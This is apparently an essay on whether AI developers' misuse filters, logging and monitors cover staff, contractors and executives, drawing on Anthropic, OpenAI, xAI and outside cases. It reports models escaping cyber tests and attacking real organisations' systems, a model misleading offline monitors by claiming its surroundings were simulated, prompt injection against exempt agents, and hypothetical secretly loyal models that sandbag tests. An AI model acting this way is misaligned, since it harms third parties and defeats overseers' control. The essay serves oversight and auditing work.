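The most direct check is for an auditor to plant test requests. With the approval of someone outside the security team, the auditor could have an engineer, a contractor and a vice-president each type the same improper but harmless request, such as asking an agent to collect a colleague's private calendar entries from a dummy account, and then trace how far each request got. If all three are in the log but none was flagged, the company is storing everyone's sessions without looking for this kind of misconduct. If the engineer's request reaches an investigator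 and the vice-president's stops at the filter, that suggests an exemption. One trial could come out that way by chance, so the auditor would need to repeat it, with enough calls each time that sampling alone couldn't explain the difference.

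## Checking whether misuse safeguards apply to staff and contractors

Log reviews find misuse only after it has happened. Misuse safeguards are meant to stop it as it happens, but developers designed most of them for customers. Employees may be subject to the same filters as customers, weaker ones, or none.

### The same request from three people

Suppose a customer, a company researcher and a contractor each ask Claude how to make a bacterium more lethal.

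If the classifier that should cut off the customer's answer misses the request, Anthropic has other safeguards on Claude Fable 5, including access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Since June, Claude has also graded its own conversations, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026). After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and the model states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation.

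On Fable 5, these self-assessments flagged 94 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated high priority, and 78 percent of all those it labeled potentially harmful. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't count harm that both miss. The false-alarm rate was 1 percent, so a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, and reviewers need the priority score to decide what to read.

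A customer who misuses Claude can lose their account. Anthropic can also impose a lighter penalty on accounts that show signs of misuse by disabling the computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer.

Anthropic is less certain to have records, because some business customers have zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a plan under which these customers would store the data in cloud systems they control, and Anthropic's safeguards could still detect misuse. The company planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn.

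The researcher may get a full answer if she has access to a model with its safeguards off. Anthropic probably logs the session, but its offline monitors mainly check for misconduct by the model. If its separate screening for bioweapons work flags her, closing an account is hardly the right response, so the next step depends on the company's personnel rules.

For eleven months, a contractor on Anthropic's rating platforms could have received an unfiltered answer too, although nobody had decided that contractors should.

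| | Customer using Fable 5 | Researcher with safeguards-off access | Contractor, May 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Can block the answer | Off, for her work | Off, by mistake |
| Record | Conversation and flags, unless the customer has zero retention | Conversation, if her use is logged; flags depend on the setting | Conversation, but no flags |
| Review | Automated grading, then people | Monitors aimed mainly at the model, plus screening for some misuse | Filter flags reached no reviewer |
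| Penalty | Loss of a tool or the account | Depends on personnel rules | Anthropic could end access, but a vendor did the hiring |

### Why developers switch safeguards off

Both the people who measure dangerous capabilities and the engineers who build filters need models with the filters off. The engineers need examples of harmful answers to train a classifier, and an unfiltered model can supply them. Anthropic also reduces cyber safeguards for some early-access partners who do defensive security work.

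Red-teaming justifies exempting some test sessions from the filters, but not all of them. Testers need the filters off to see whether the model itself refuses a request, but a blanket exemption would also turn the filters off in sessions meant to test whether they can be broken. Most other staff, such as those using a model to write code or summarise contracts, rarely need an exemption.

When someone needs to work without the safeguards, the permission should state a purpose specific enough for a reviewer to check. If the purpose is "testing whether the new model can help someone culture anthrax", a reviewer could notice that half the sessions were about breaking into a bank, whereas "research" would cover almost anything.

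The permission should also expire. Otherwise people keep it when they change jobs. If the test runs for three weeks, the permission should end after three weeks, and the researcher can ask for more time.

Logging has to stay on, and the filter should keep scoring requests. A classifier can score a request without blocking it, so the researcher can keep working and there is still a record of what the filter would have stopped. Self-assessment could work the same way, since it grades a conversation after the model has answered. A red-teamer would trigger many flags, but the reviewer could compare them with the stated purpose of the work.

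The reviewer must be someone other than the user, because a researcher who reviews her own sessions can explain away anything in them. Preferably, the user should also have no say over the reviewer's pay or promotion.

If a researcher's exemption also covers the agents working for her, an attacker might exploit it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers this risk in its August report, using the case of an exempt agent with broad internet access that encounters a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants to hijack an agent. Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with bioweapons this way. It argues that people already have a strong financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, yet no large operation seems to have succeeded. That is decent evidence against mass hijacking, but weaker evidence that a patient attacker with one target would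 fail. Exempting a single task, rather than everything the researcher's account runs, would reduce both risks.

Anthropic's May 2025 report on safeguards listed "exploiting exemptions for trusted users" as a way for attackers to misuse its models. An accidental exemption on its rating platforms began that month.

### The contractor case

The classifiers missing from the rating platforms were part of the stronger safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 and described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The gap had therefore existed since Anthropic introduced those safeguards.

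The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi all cite the August report's figures of about 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,660 exchanges per person. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less advanced attackers it plans for.

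The software flag behind the gap turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers caught. A good reason to exempt a contractor from blocking doesn't justify exempting them from logging. But anyone who approved an exemption from blocking would also have approved turning off the log, perhaps without knowing it.

When logs are missing, the absence of flags can look like good behaviour. A manager who checked the platforms' flags during those eleven months would have found none. That should have raised suspicion, because some contractors were assigned to request harmful material, and a working filter would have flagged them regularly. Auditors elsewhere can apply the same test by counting flags for each group of users. If a large group has none, they should check that the filter is running before concluding that the group is behaving well.

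Anthropic intended the flag for internal use, so the error was giving contractors a setting meant for staff. If the flag had the same effect on staff traffic, it also exempted some employees from the classifiers' log, as intended. That would be more relevant to whether Anthropic monitors its own people than the mistake with contractors. To find out whether staff were exempt, an auditor would need the list of accounts with the flag and a sample of their records.

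### What Anthropic's search could find

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in the surviving transcripts from the period and flag harmful biology. Of the 1,197 transcripts it rated high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

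This was a serious effort that would probably have caught large-scale misuse, but it could more easily have missed a few careful people. The model searched what people typed, so it could overlook an innocent-sounding question that drew a dangerous answer. The random sample of 30 was also small. If it came from the 378 flagged transcripts, and 35 of those were real misuse disguised as red-teaming, there was about a 5 percent chance that it included none of the 35.

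The Next Web's account doesn't mention anyone reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Most were probably legitimate tests. But if Anthropic cleared them because of who sent them, it reviewed employees less strictly than contractors.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes serious help with a weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi disagrees, since someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. Even if serious help does take weeks, short conversations are only partly reassuring, because the same contractor could return every day. Grouping the messages by person would be a better test than judging each transcript alone.

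The filters have covered the platforms since April 2026. A more lasting fix would separate blocking from recording, so that no blocking setting could affect the record. Anthropic also corrected its February Risk Report, which had not treated the rating platforms as a source of risk. It now says the risk from its models at the time was low rather than very low. After the discovery, it also considered similar gaps more likely. thezvi suspects that people who get past the classifiers may often be using gaps like this one, without needing a clever jailbreak.

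In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors deliberately broke the rules. They exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model directly, and used models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip and cut it off within a day. The contractors reached no model weights or customer data.

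### Tests with the safeguards off in July

The people running capability tests had permission to switch off the safeguards, but the models then attacked systems outside the tests.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that they used a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the models' actions.

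Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The models did not need to escape the test environment, because a configuration mistake in the outside partner's exercises had left them connected to the internet, although the prompts told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic ran the models without the cyber safeguards it puts on released versions, as is standard in such tests.

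A third set of incidents came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July it ran one exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, models acted against real targets. ai.rud.is counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which was running with its cyber classifiers disabled.

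In September, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's cyber classifiers, had they been in place, would have blocked all three of the incidents it had first disclosed. But they would also have interfered with the tests, which instructed the models to attack a target. Such tests need a different control that allows the attack on the practice target and stops anything beyond it.

Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment and had monitored only some high-risk tests live. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to intervene.

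Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but an automated search had left out others. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three incidents were the only ones. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, and among them a fourth incident, from January.

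The company then checked whether its newer monitors would have done better. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A set of offline monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the worst case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated misled them. An employee who begins a dangerous request with a plausible account of her job might mislead a monitor in the same way. A reviewer should therefore check the stated purpose against the permission the company granted rather than what the user typed.

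### What changed after the incidents

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before restarting, it deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber tests into stronger isolation.

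Every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now has to meet new conditions. By default the test environment has no internet access, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. A monitor configured with these limits runs throughout, and it alerts a person and stops the run if the model crosses them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself. It was also preparing rules for partners who use Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

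These conditions come close to a bounded exemption for a model. The permitted targets define the exemption's purpose, and the monitor keeps running when the filters are off. The conditions do less to constrain the person running the test. A monitor that knows the permitted targets can stop an agent from attacking a bank, but it would let the attack continue if the tester had listed the bank as a target, so someone other than the tester has to approve the list.

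### Alan Chan's criticism

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington on 29 September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that internal safeguards had not been deployed. He thought that running models with "cyber safeguards off", together with too little red-teaming, was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", according to Gioino, but he didn't name a specific case. He also doubted that the tests labs publish before a release reflect how the labs themselves use the models. The day before, Chan had published a paper on AI-driven AI research with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder of Anthropic.

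Both companies agree with Chan that safeguards were off, and differ from him mainly in emphasis. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. On this view, the main failure was in isolation. But because the filters had been deliberately switched off, the company depended more heavily on that isolation, which it hadn't checked well enough.

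Chan also said that outsiders can't completely trust the labs to report on the safety of their models. Anthropic's record partly supports him. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew its claim that Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were simulated, as Anthropic had relied too much on the model's statements about its beliefs. But Anthropic found and published these corrections itself.

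The July incidents don't establish his broader claim that safeguards are missing from internal use. Those were tests in which the developers had a reason to remove the filters, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an engineer uses the same model for routine coding.

### Controls on internal use

The controls that Anthropic announced on 31 August apply to its internal *inference*, the running of trained models. They are meant to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations", but the company gave few details. One possible design would put a safeguard between employees and the model. If an engineer reused an old script that started agents with their permission checks off, the safeguard would block them until she turned the protections back on or showed an approved exemption. The agents that deleted other people's jobs on Anthropic's sensitive cluster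 were started in much the same way.

The word "accidentally" limits the promise. A control against accidents can be a default that any user can override, which would not stop an employee who wanted weaker protections. The mitigations in Anthropic's post also mostly concern agents that escape or misbehave, so a control could enforce all of them and still let an employee use a model without its biological filters.

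An auditor could test the finished control with three accounts. An ordinary engineer runs the old script, and the control should stop it. A tester with an approved exemption runs the same script, which should work and leave a record. A senior manager without an exemption tries to override the control, and the attempt should fail.

Other useful figures would be the number of employees and contractors with safeguards-off access, the number of permissions with no end date, and the number of exempt sessions reviewed by someone other than the user. Anthropic's August post gives no count of staff with such access. A high count wouldn't prove carelessness, since a company that tests more will need more exemptions. Being unable to produce a count would be a bigger problem, because the company couldn't know whose sessions to review.

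Penalties are harder to judge from public cases. OpenAI fired the engineer accused of hiding a recording device, who had also allegedly asked an internal AI agent about executives' meetings. But the device was reason enough to dismiss him, so the case doesn't show whether his questions alone would have had consequences. The case of the contractors who obtained the API key is more relevant, because their offense was misusing the models. The Next Web describes how Anthropic shut off their access, but not whether they kept their jobs. Without naming anyone, a developer could publish how many staff and contractors it investigated for misusing a model each year, and how many lost their access or their job.

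## Checking whether monitoring reaches executives

A developer could publish every figure suggested so far without including its executives in any of them. Anthropic has written at length about how it monitors internal use, but it has not said outright in any of the statements described so far that it logs its chief executive's sessions, that anyone reviews them, or that he needs a second person's approval to access the model weights.

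### Stated, implied and absent

Coverage of executives is *stated* if a developer names them, and *implied* if it uses a phrase such as "all employees" that would normally include them. Otherwise it is *absent*. Sorted this way, Anthropic's statements look like this:

| Control | Anthropic's wording | Finding for executives |
|---|---|---|
| Controls against insider misuse | Restrictions on staff "up to and including the company's CEO" | Stated, but as a recommendation to the whole industry |
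| Two-party authorisation | Listed among its security measures, with no mention of rank | Implied |
| Offline monitoring | "Most internal users" | Weakly implied, since executives could be among the rest |
| August extension of monitoring | "Most other forms" of internal agent use | Weakly implied, since it describes uses and not people |
| "Eyes on everything" records | "Insiders (both human and AI)" | Implied, for a system due in January |
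| Penalties for an executive who misuses a model | None in these statements | Absent |

In the recommendation that names the CEO, Anthropic says a developer would probably need an internal usage policy, meaning rules for what its own people may do with its models, and would have to enforce it at every rank. The developer would also have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than its public products, and for someone altering a model without permission.

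Anthropic thinks its own systems could plausibly reach the level of automated research covered by this recommendation as soon as early 2027. The company may therefore be months away from the point when, by its own advice, no chief executive should be able to escape the rules. It is unclear from the recommendation whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is under any such controls today.

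General terms such as "employees" are weaker evidence than they look that monitoring covers executives. On its roadmap page, Anthropic says it shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees "as well as our board" and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It evidently doesn't count outside directors as employees in that sentence, and it may not count them elsewhere either. An older version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, listed "internal employees" among the attackers the company would defend against, but excluded people who had a way to reach the model weights.

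A developer's silence about monitoring its executives doesn't prove that they are exempt. Publishing how a company monitors its chief executive could help an attacker hijack that person's account. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a proposal from the AI policy institute IAPS, recommends that developers send most insider-threat indicators to regulators in confidence. A developer that followed this advice might monitor its executives closely and publish nothing about it.

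Anthropic already withholds some details of this kind. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic concedes in its August report that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring" of internal use, but explains them only in the unredacted version. Someone from METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Keeping the remaining ones secret makes sense, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether any engineer can use them, which would be a security flaw, or only executives can, which would be closer to an exemption.

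The simplest check is to ask the developer whether its offline monitor samples the chief executive's sessions, at what rate, and who can change that setting. A company that does monitor its chief executive would reveal almost no sensitive information by saying so. Failure to answer would therefore be stronger evidence that it doesn't than the absence of the subject from a report about misbehaving models.

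### The argument that leaders are the greatest insider risk

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for controls on leadership. They argue that a very small group, perhaps one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, and that leaders of AI companies are among the most likely to try. They conclude that a developer's security must work even against its most senior insiders.

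"AI-Enabled Coups," published in April 2025, assumes AI far more capable than the models of that time. The AI would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and a company might run millions of copies of it. If AI never becomes that capable, a coup of this kind won't be possible, although an executive could still abuse a weaker model in lesser ways.

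Their next premise is that leaders can direct how a model is trained. In one of their scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want it to have ethical limits as well as legal ones, but management says this would hurt productivity, so the system follows any lawful instruction. The chief executive could then tell it to give the next model a *secret loyalty*, a disposition to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successor, and so on until governments and armies were using models with the same loyalty.

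Leaders can also get access that nobody else has. Companies will probably restrict who may use their models as the models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, perhaps by saying that monitoring slows work or creates legal liability. The liability excuse is plausible because opponents in a lawsuit can demand a company's logs, so an executive who wants no record of a session can present the lack of logging as ordinary legal caution. Leaders also influence who gets computing power, so they could run far more copies of a model for their own projects than an employee could.

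The last premise is that leaders have authority over the people who would have to stop them. Forethought thinks employees would struggle to block a demand for unmonitored access even if they wanted to. Once AI systems do the research, a leader may not need those employees.

This premise is the best supported of the three because it requires no advance in AI and already holds at any company where the head of security reports to the chief executive. The premise about training is more speculative. Forethought itself judged in 2025 that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model would take much technical work and that colleagues would notice. The premise about access is in between. Keeping future models internal would narrow access, though not necessarily to executives.

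A monitoring system that doesn't cover executives leaves out the people with the greatest opportunity to carry out such plans, though none of this is evidence that any particular leader has them.

Amodei accepts part of the argument. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses authoritarian governments and then calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He points out that these companies control large data centres, train the strongest models, know best how to use them and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. They could, for example, use their products to brainwash their users. He thinks the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

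He spoke more personally in a later podcast interview, reported by Fortune (2026), saying he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had ended up with a few company leaders, "almost by accident". Both remarks are welcome from someone in his position, but neither shows that he is under scrutiny himself. The quoted passage also concerns what a company could do to the public, whereas Forethought worries mainly about how a leader could use the company.

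### Would anyone stop them?

Today, staff would probably notice if someone trained a model to be secretly loyal, because training a frontier model involves many people and information leaks from AI companies, as Mills's reporting on unreleased models shows. Forethought argues that this protection disappears as AI takes over the research, because fewer people see the work. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on tests so that colleagues and outside auditors underestimate it.

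Noticing a problem doesn't always stop it. OpenAI reportedly went ahead with its tests despite employees' security warnings. A record of the executives' decision would at least show who knew what.

A second objection is that the models may refuse, as Anthropic has designed Claude to do. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make those others unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The document's examples of illegitimate conduct include planning a coup and putting hidden loyalties into AI systems. It also lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society among the few things Claude must never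 do.

The constitution also distinguishes between Anthropic and the people who work there. Claude should assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic, and should distrust unverified claims that a message comes from the company. Authority comes from Anthropic's official decision-making processes. If an individual or group inside the company, even a founder, tries to bypass those processes, their instructions about how to train or oversee Claude are in principle no more legitimate than those of someone who stole the weights.

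This is a real safeguard, and it is unusual for a company to tell its product to disobey it. But it has several weaknesses.

A model can refuse to help with misuse only if it recognises it. Anthropic intends Claude's absolute prohibitions to decide only flagrant cases, and leaves the rest to Claude's judgement. An executive planning something improper could split the work into routine tasks, such as cleaning a data set or drafting a reorganisation. Forethought warns that some misuse may become visible only over many sessions, which is a reason to log and review sessions even when the model is good at refusing improper requests.

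Leaders also influence which rules the model learns. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of amending the document or who must approve a change. He thinks it is too early to make amendment difficult, which is fair for such a new text. But an executive who could quietly rewrite a rule wouldn't need to persuade the model to break it. The constitution mentions, but doesn't describe, internal mechanisms meant to stop Anthropic's official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully. The company hopes to strengthen them.

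Not every model has these limits. Forethought notes that employees at AI companies can use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, and that technical staff routinely retrain models for research. That retraining could weaken a model's refusals. An executive whose request the standard model refused might ask for a different model.

Refusing a request doesn't alert anyone else to it, either. Claude's constitution directs it to raise concerns or decline if it thinks an instruction is wrong, rather than take drastic action on its own. That is sensible for a system that often lacks context and can be fooled. But if an executive asks for help hiding a test result from the board, Claude declines, and nobody logs the session, the executive can rephrase the request and try again without anyone else knowing. Forethought would go further and have AI systems alert independent people when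 someone asks for help with a coup.

For a time, Anthropic also checked samples of its later-stage training data for conflicts with the constitution, which bears on whether a leader could tamper with training unnoticed. In October, it reported that the check had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, and that it no longer runs the check routinely. Stopping routine checks is a reasonable way to save effort if the aim is to catch mistakes. The result is less reassuring about deliberate tampering, because the check would also have come back clean if nobody had yet tried. The goal behind the check was limited to Anthropic's main models at first, with internal-only models to follow later, so a leader's private version would have fallen outside it.

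Anthropic's signatures on internal model output could expose someone who swapped in an altered model, but not a loyalty that someone had trained into the weights before they were approved.

A third objection is that leaders have too much to lose by attempting a coup. The founder of a frontier developer is already rich and influential, and a failed coup would mean prison. Forethought answers that many people who would never set out to seize power might take it if an easy opportunity came along. On that view, controls that a determined leader could remove can still work, because they prevent the opportunity from arising. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might dismantle many of its proposed safeguards, but replies that other powerful people would resist and that cheap, well-established controls are harder to justify removing.

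The objection is even weaker when applied to smaller abuses. An executive might use an unreleased model to read a rival's messages, identify a journalist's source or prepare for a fight with the board. The chance of serious punishment is low, and the temptation is more ordinary. These uses alone could justify logging executives' sessions, even to people who don't believe in AI-enabled coups. Executives with reputations to protect should also see some advantage in a log, since it can help show that they did nothing wrong.

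### Episodes at xAI and OpenAI

Two well-known episodes show how reviews can fail near the top of an AI company, although neither involved anything like a coup.

In February 2025, users found that the instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Musk runs xAI. Igor Babuschkin, one of its co-founders, said an employee had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and bypassed the required review. It promised to publish them, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

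xAI's May statement didn't identify the person or their rank, so it can't show that a leader was responsible. It does show that one person could change what a widely used model told the public despite a rule requiring review. The February change is awkward for a different reason. If Babuschkin's account is right, an employee altered the product in a way that favoured the boss without being told to. A monitor that looked only for improper orders from executives would have found none.

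Users caught both changes quickly because Grok's answers were public and the changes were crude. A subtle change to a model that only a few executives used would have been harder to catch. Both changes were also to written instructions, and such changes are much easier to make and reverse than changes to training.

At OpenAI, the dispute is about what Sam Altman, the chief executive, told colleagues about safety approvals before the board briefly removed him in November 2023. Helen Toner, then a director, said on a podcast in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one. Altman also reportedly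 told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need that board's review. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied saying this. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati said that what Altman told her about this was not true.

OpenAI gives a different account of the dismissal. A law firm it hired to investigate concluded in 2024 that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or security. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, since a misunderstanding or a falsehood about an approval could damage trust without making a product unsafe. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who wrote a long memo to the directors criticising Altman, said in a 2025 deposition in the same lawsuit that most of the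 memo's screenshots had come from Murati, so several of the accusations may trace back to one person.

Whatever Altman meant, his colleagues could check his statements against another source, because Toner could ask for documents and Murati could call a lawyer. If a chief executive can say that an approval exists and nobody keeps a separate record of approvals, following the rule is voluntary. An auditor can check for such a record by picking ten releases or internal deployments and asking the reviewing body, not the executive, for its decision on each.

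### Evidence from older industries

AI companies are too new to have much of a record of misconduct at each rank, but other businesses have one. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases in which people stole from or defrauded their employer. Its 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases.

| Rank of the main offender | Share of cases | Median loss |
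|---|---|---|
| Employee | 37% | $60,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $184,000 |
| Owner or executive | 19% | $500,000 |

Owners and executives make up far less than a fifth of most workforces, so they are overrepresented in these cases. Their typical fraud also cost more than eight times as much as an ordinary employee's, partly because they can reach more money. The figures exclude undiscovered frauds, which may be more common among people who can control an investigation. Money and model access differ, but authority makes both easier to misuse. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases and internal audit 14 percent, so a company that relied on its monitoring software alone would miss a great deal.

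Uber shows how a promise to cover everyone can fail in practice. In 2014, journalists reported that staff could follow customers' journeys on an internal tool called "God View", and that a senior manager had used it to track a reporter. Uber responded that its policy restricted access to riders' data by "all employees at every level" and that specialists monitored such access. In a 2017 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Uber had built an automated monitoring system in December 2014 and stopped using it less than a year later. According to the complaint, Uber didn't follow up promptly on alerts about possible misuse for about the next nine months, and for roughly the first six of those it monitored access only to the accounts of a select group of internal users, such as its executives.

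Uber settled the case. If the complaint was accurate, the monitoring covered executives only as people to protect. An AI developer could unintentionally do the same, for instance by setting an alert for every search of the chief executive's files but none for the chief executive's own searches. Because "executives are covered" could describe either kind of monitoring, an auditor should ask whether executives' own searches trigger alerts.

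Securities firms have a more deliberate version of the problem. American rules require them to keep business messages so that regulators can read them later. In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules, fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million because staff had discussed business by text and WhatsApp on personal phones. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, whose jobs included enforcing the rule, had done the same. In September 2022, 16 more firms agreed to pay over $1.1 billion in total, and the regulator again found that supervisors and senior executives were involved.

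None of this was visible in the firms' official archives, because the missing messages had never entered them. Investigators found the gap by having firms collect messages from the personal devices of a sample of senior and junior staff. A log of executives' use of an AI model could look just as complete while the executives worked through an assistant's account or a personal subscription. A checker could compare the log with other traces of the same work. If an executive presents a forty-page analysis that a model plainly helped to write, and the log shows no session that week, someone used a model outside the accounts the log covers.

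### Monitoring that runs downward

AI developers have found it easier to build tools for watching their staff. In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to find people who leaked to the press. Staff gave it a published article, and it searched internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails for the same information, then suggested who might have had access. The hidden recording device in OpenAI's conference room shows that the company has good reason to look for insiders.

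The report leaves open whether the search includes executives' own messages. This affects accuracy as well as fairness, because executives know the most secrets and often talk to journalists. If the tool can't read their messages, it will still produce a list of suspects, and an assistant who received the leaked document may be at the top even if an executive leaked it. Whoever runs the search also needs someone to report to if the result points to the chief executive.

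At xAI, the most closely monitored staff were low-ranking. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that the company had told the tutors who help train Grok to install Hubstaff, a program that can record the websites and applications a worker uses. It also reported that some would have to install it on their own computers. Nothing in the instruction suggests that executives ran the program too.

Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on the work computers of its US staff to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes as examples from which AI agents could learn to use a computer. Meta said it wouldn't use the data to assess performance. That description of who is tracked would include executives based in the United States, as would "all employees at every level" at Uber, but neither confirms that executives are monitored in practice. A list of the computers running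 the software would show whether Meta's executives are included, and its IT department could produce that list without revealing any keystrokes.

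## Checking who outside management can see the records

Logs are no check on a chief executive who can have them altered, deleted or left unread. Control over executives therefore depends on people outside management. If one of them holds the records or can demand them, that person can review an executive's conduct without the executive's permission.

A reader outside management may still see only a summary, depend on the company for a salary, or have nobody to tell. For Anthropic, the possible readers compare as follows.

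| Reader | What it may see | Who appoints and pays it | Whom it can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review team | Unredacted risk reports, plus whatever else management allows | Anthropic | Management, and the public if Anthropic agrees |
| Board | Company records that bear on a director's duties | Shareholders and the Trust choose the directors; the company normally pays them | Other directors, or a court |
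| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The unredacted roadmap and notice of major corporate changes | Trustees choose their successors and have no financial stake | The board |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team sees, with exclusions | METR, with money from donors and governments | The public, after any redactions |
| California's authorities | Summaries of risk from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | The state | Other parts of government |
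| Whistleblower | Whatever the job exposes | Anthropic or a vendor | Managers, state and federal authorities |

### Review teams, the board and the Trust

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team writes its own critique of the company's reports on sabotage by its models. This helps guard against mistakes, but management hires the team and decides what it can see. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's responsible scaling officer, who oversees compliance with its safety policy, is co-founder Sam McCandlish, so the person who checks compliance is part of the leadership. Anthropic partly addressed this in the 2024 version of the policy, which let staff report breaches to the officer anonymously. Anthropic also promised a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct. An equivalent route for reports about any executive would be easy to write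 into the policy.

Directors have the strongest legal claim to the records. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law gives every director a court-enforceable right to inspect the books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. But directors have to know what to ask for, and they usually learn what records exist from management, whose chief executive also sits on the board. A director who had never heard of an unlogged executive account, for example, would have no reason to ask about it. Helen Toner could test Sam Altman's account of OpenAI's safety approvals because she knew there should be paperwork.

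It also matters who can remove the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body whose members hold no stake in the company, to avoid that kind of dependence. It designed the Trust to eventually choose a majority of the board. The Trust's independence is limited, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without its consent. Its main power is choosing directors, so if the trustees suspected an executive of misusing a model, their clearest remedy would be to appoint a director who would look into it.

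The Trust could also have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but according to thezvi it had not. METR has since published reviews of two sections, in October and November, and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic commissioned the October review. An outside review requested by the Trust would be a better test of control, because management couldn't choose the reviewer or the question.

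### What METR's reviews checked

In its earlier reviews, METR looked for weak points in Anthropic's written argument that its models posed little risk, rather than conducting an audit in the usual sense.

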